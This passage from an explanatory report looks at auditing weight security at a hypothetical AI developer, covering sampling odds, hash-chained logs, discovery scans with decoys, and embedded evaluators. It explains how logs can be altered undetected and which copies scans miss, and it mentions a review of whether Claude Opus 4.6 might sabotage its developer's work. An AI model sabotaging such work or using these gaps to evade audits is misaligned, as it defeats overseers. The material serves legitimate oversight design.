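An auditor who checks 60 exports and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 percent are faulty, but the result is still consistent with a fault rate of 1 percent. The EU's AI Office could, as suggested earlier, pick twenty entries from a company's registry and ask to see the machines. If 5 percent of the entries were wrong, a sample of twenty would include none of them 36 percent of the time.

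The formula assumes that the total number of exports is much larger than the sample. If Quillmere made only 40 exports in a year, two of them faulty, a sample of 25 would miss both with a probability of

(15 × 14) ÷ (40 × 39) ≈ 13 percent

which is less than half the figure in the table. With so few exports, though, the auditor may as well check all of them.

Random sampling works well for finding habitual carelessness but is likely to miss a single theft. If one of 400 exports was a theft, a random sample of 60 would miss it 85 percent of the time. Software can instead compare every large transfer with its request and approvals and list those that don't match. The auditor then examines the mismatches and tests the software by feeding it a few made-up transfers without approvals.

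Neither method measures the quality of an approval. If the deputy approves every request four seconds after it arrives, the log will still show two approvals for each export and the auditor will find no fault. The auditor might detect the problem by checking the approval times or asking the deputy what one of the exports was for.

### Logs that reveal later changes

All this checking relies on logs that staff could alter. A *hash-chained log* makes alterations visible, because the software computes each entry's hash from the entry's contents together with the previous hash:

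hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, contents of entry *n*)

Suppose that an export went ahead with only one approval.

| Entry | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request to export d4 | 4f |
| 2 | Approval by the custodian | a1 |
| 3 | Transfer of 500 GB | 7c |
| 4 | Erasure of the temporary copy | e9 |

That evening an administrator tries to hide the mistake by inserting an approval from the deputy between entries 2 and 3. The new entry gets the hash 5b. But the software computed 7c from a1, and anyone who recomputes that hash from 5b gets a different result, so the chain breaks at that point.

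An administrator with full control of the log can get around this by quickly recomputing every later hash. The altered log is then consistent and ends in, say, d0. To catch this, Quillmere sends the latest hash to its outside auditor every hour. The auditor already has e9 and can see that the log no longer produces that hash. The auditor doesn't need the log's contents, and the hash reveals nothing useful about them. The administrator can still alter entries made since the last hourly hash without this check detecting it.

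The chain protects entries once the software writes them. It can't show whether the entries are true or whether the software recorded every event. Quillmere's transfer program therefore writes an entry every minute, even when nothing happens. If someone stops the program to move a file unobserved, the log will have a gap.

### Copies missing from the register

An auditor can check that each copy listed in the asset register is on the machine recorded for it. Because these checks start from the register, they can't find unlisted copies, such as the 4-bit version that an engineer left on a test server in the earlier example.

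The auditor has to start with the files on the machines and check them against the register. A *discovery scan* is a program that searches drives for files that may be weights. It can use several clues, each of which misses some files.

| Clue | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a known file | Exact copies, even after someone renames them | Any version that differs by one bit |
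| File format | Fine-tuned and quantized versions | Encrypted or repackaged files |
| Size | Any very large file, encrypted or not | A copy split into small pieces |
| Disk space in use | Machines that hold more data than their listed files explain | Copies small enough to pass as ordinary data |

Network records help too. Anthropic reports that to introduce bandwidth limits, it had to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks. It also uses honeypots, decoys that honest users have no reason to access.

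Quillmere can estimate how well its scans work by hiding decoy files. Suppose the security team places 20 on machines around the company, and the scan finds 17 of them along with six real copies that nobody had registered. The scan's detection rate is about 85 percent, so the likely number of unregistered copies is

6 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 7

and about one is still out there. This is only a rough estimate, because with 20 decoys the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 97 percent. It also assumes that the decoys resemble the copies people really forget. If the team hid all 20 on servers, the result doesn't apply to a drive in someone's desk.

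A scan can't reach computers that the company doesn't know about or doesn't own, so an auditor can't honestly certify that Quillmere has no unlisted copies of Tern. The auditor can report only how many machines the scan covered, what share of all known machines that was, how many decoys it found and what it couldn't reach.

### Internal auditors and outside reviewers

An internal audit department checks other parts of the company and ideally reports to the board of directors. It can examine everything on any day, including material that outsiders may not see, so it suits frequent tasks such as comparing the firewall's list with the approvals each week. But its members are paid by the company they check. METR found some form of accountability, internal or external, in all twelve policies, often as an intention to explore it.

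Outside reviews of frontier developers became more common in 2025 and 2026, though most covered subjects other than weight storage. In a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR (2026) reviewed the full text of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work and judged the redactions in the public version, including whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them. Quillmere could ask an auditor to do the same with the public summary of its security.

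In the review that came closest to covering model weights, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal security and agent-monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's March 2026 summary. Reading a policy would not have revealed them, and checking a sample of past approvals probably wouldn't have either.

Evaluating AI models is an immature science. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR it is very hard to make test results mean much outside the settings of the test. Checks on weights are easier in this respect, because checking whether a copy is on a certain drive doesn't require predicting how a model will behave.

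### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to a team of *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would verify that it follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the training process. He wrote that they could check these practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

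Amodei's description of the role doesn't mention weights, registers or signing keys. Security could come under "safety practices and commitments", because Anthropic has made commitments about protecting its weights, but an evaluator would be wise to confirm in writing that it is included. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced the consulting firm as its first partner for this work and acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see.

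Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees received Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems in October. Anthropic grades its evaluators in three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
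| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require certain redactions |
| Third (METR) | Like an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier |

METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. RAND pointed out that a reader might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, so METR presumably can't open the weight files either. The checks described here don't require opening them. A list of locations, sizes and hashes is enough to compare a register with the drives, provided the company leaves out file names that describe the layers. The limit on customer data could make signing keys harder to examine, because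 the log of issued tokens contains customers' account names. Quillmere could replace each name with a code before an evaluator looked for tokens that the API accepted but the identity service never issued.

Embedded evaluators also increase the number of insiders. For these checks, Quillmere would let them read logs and request scans but not copy weights.

### Who controls what the evaluators publish

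Companies and evaluators had argued about publication for weeks before the October announcement. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control as late as October 5. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports.

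Escorting auditors in a server room may be reasonable, but escorting them during interviews is a bad idea, because an engineer is unlikely to mention an unregistered copy in front of a colleague from the legal department. METR has asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access.

The other dispute is over evaluators' independence. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and shouldn't depend on it financially. But it will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded reviewers should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Payment alone doesn't make a review worthless, since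 companies also pay their financial auditors. However, those auditors work under professional standards and legal duties that embedded evaluators of AI companies don't yet have.

The promises are also voluntary. In the accord signed at the White House in September 2026, six technology companies each pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator of its choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed legislation that would cover auditing and embedded evaluators.

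For Quillmere, the terms of the contract matter more than the evaluator's title. The evaluator should be able to choose which exports and machines to examine, see the firewall's records as well as the register, and publish the results as numbers. A published finding might read: "We examined 60 of 412 exports, chosen from network records. Two lacked a second approval. A scan covered 94 percent of known machines and found 17 of 20 decoys. We could not examine one data center." Quillmere could have the evaluator withhold the data center's name without making the finding much less useful.
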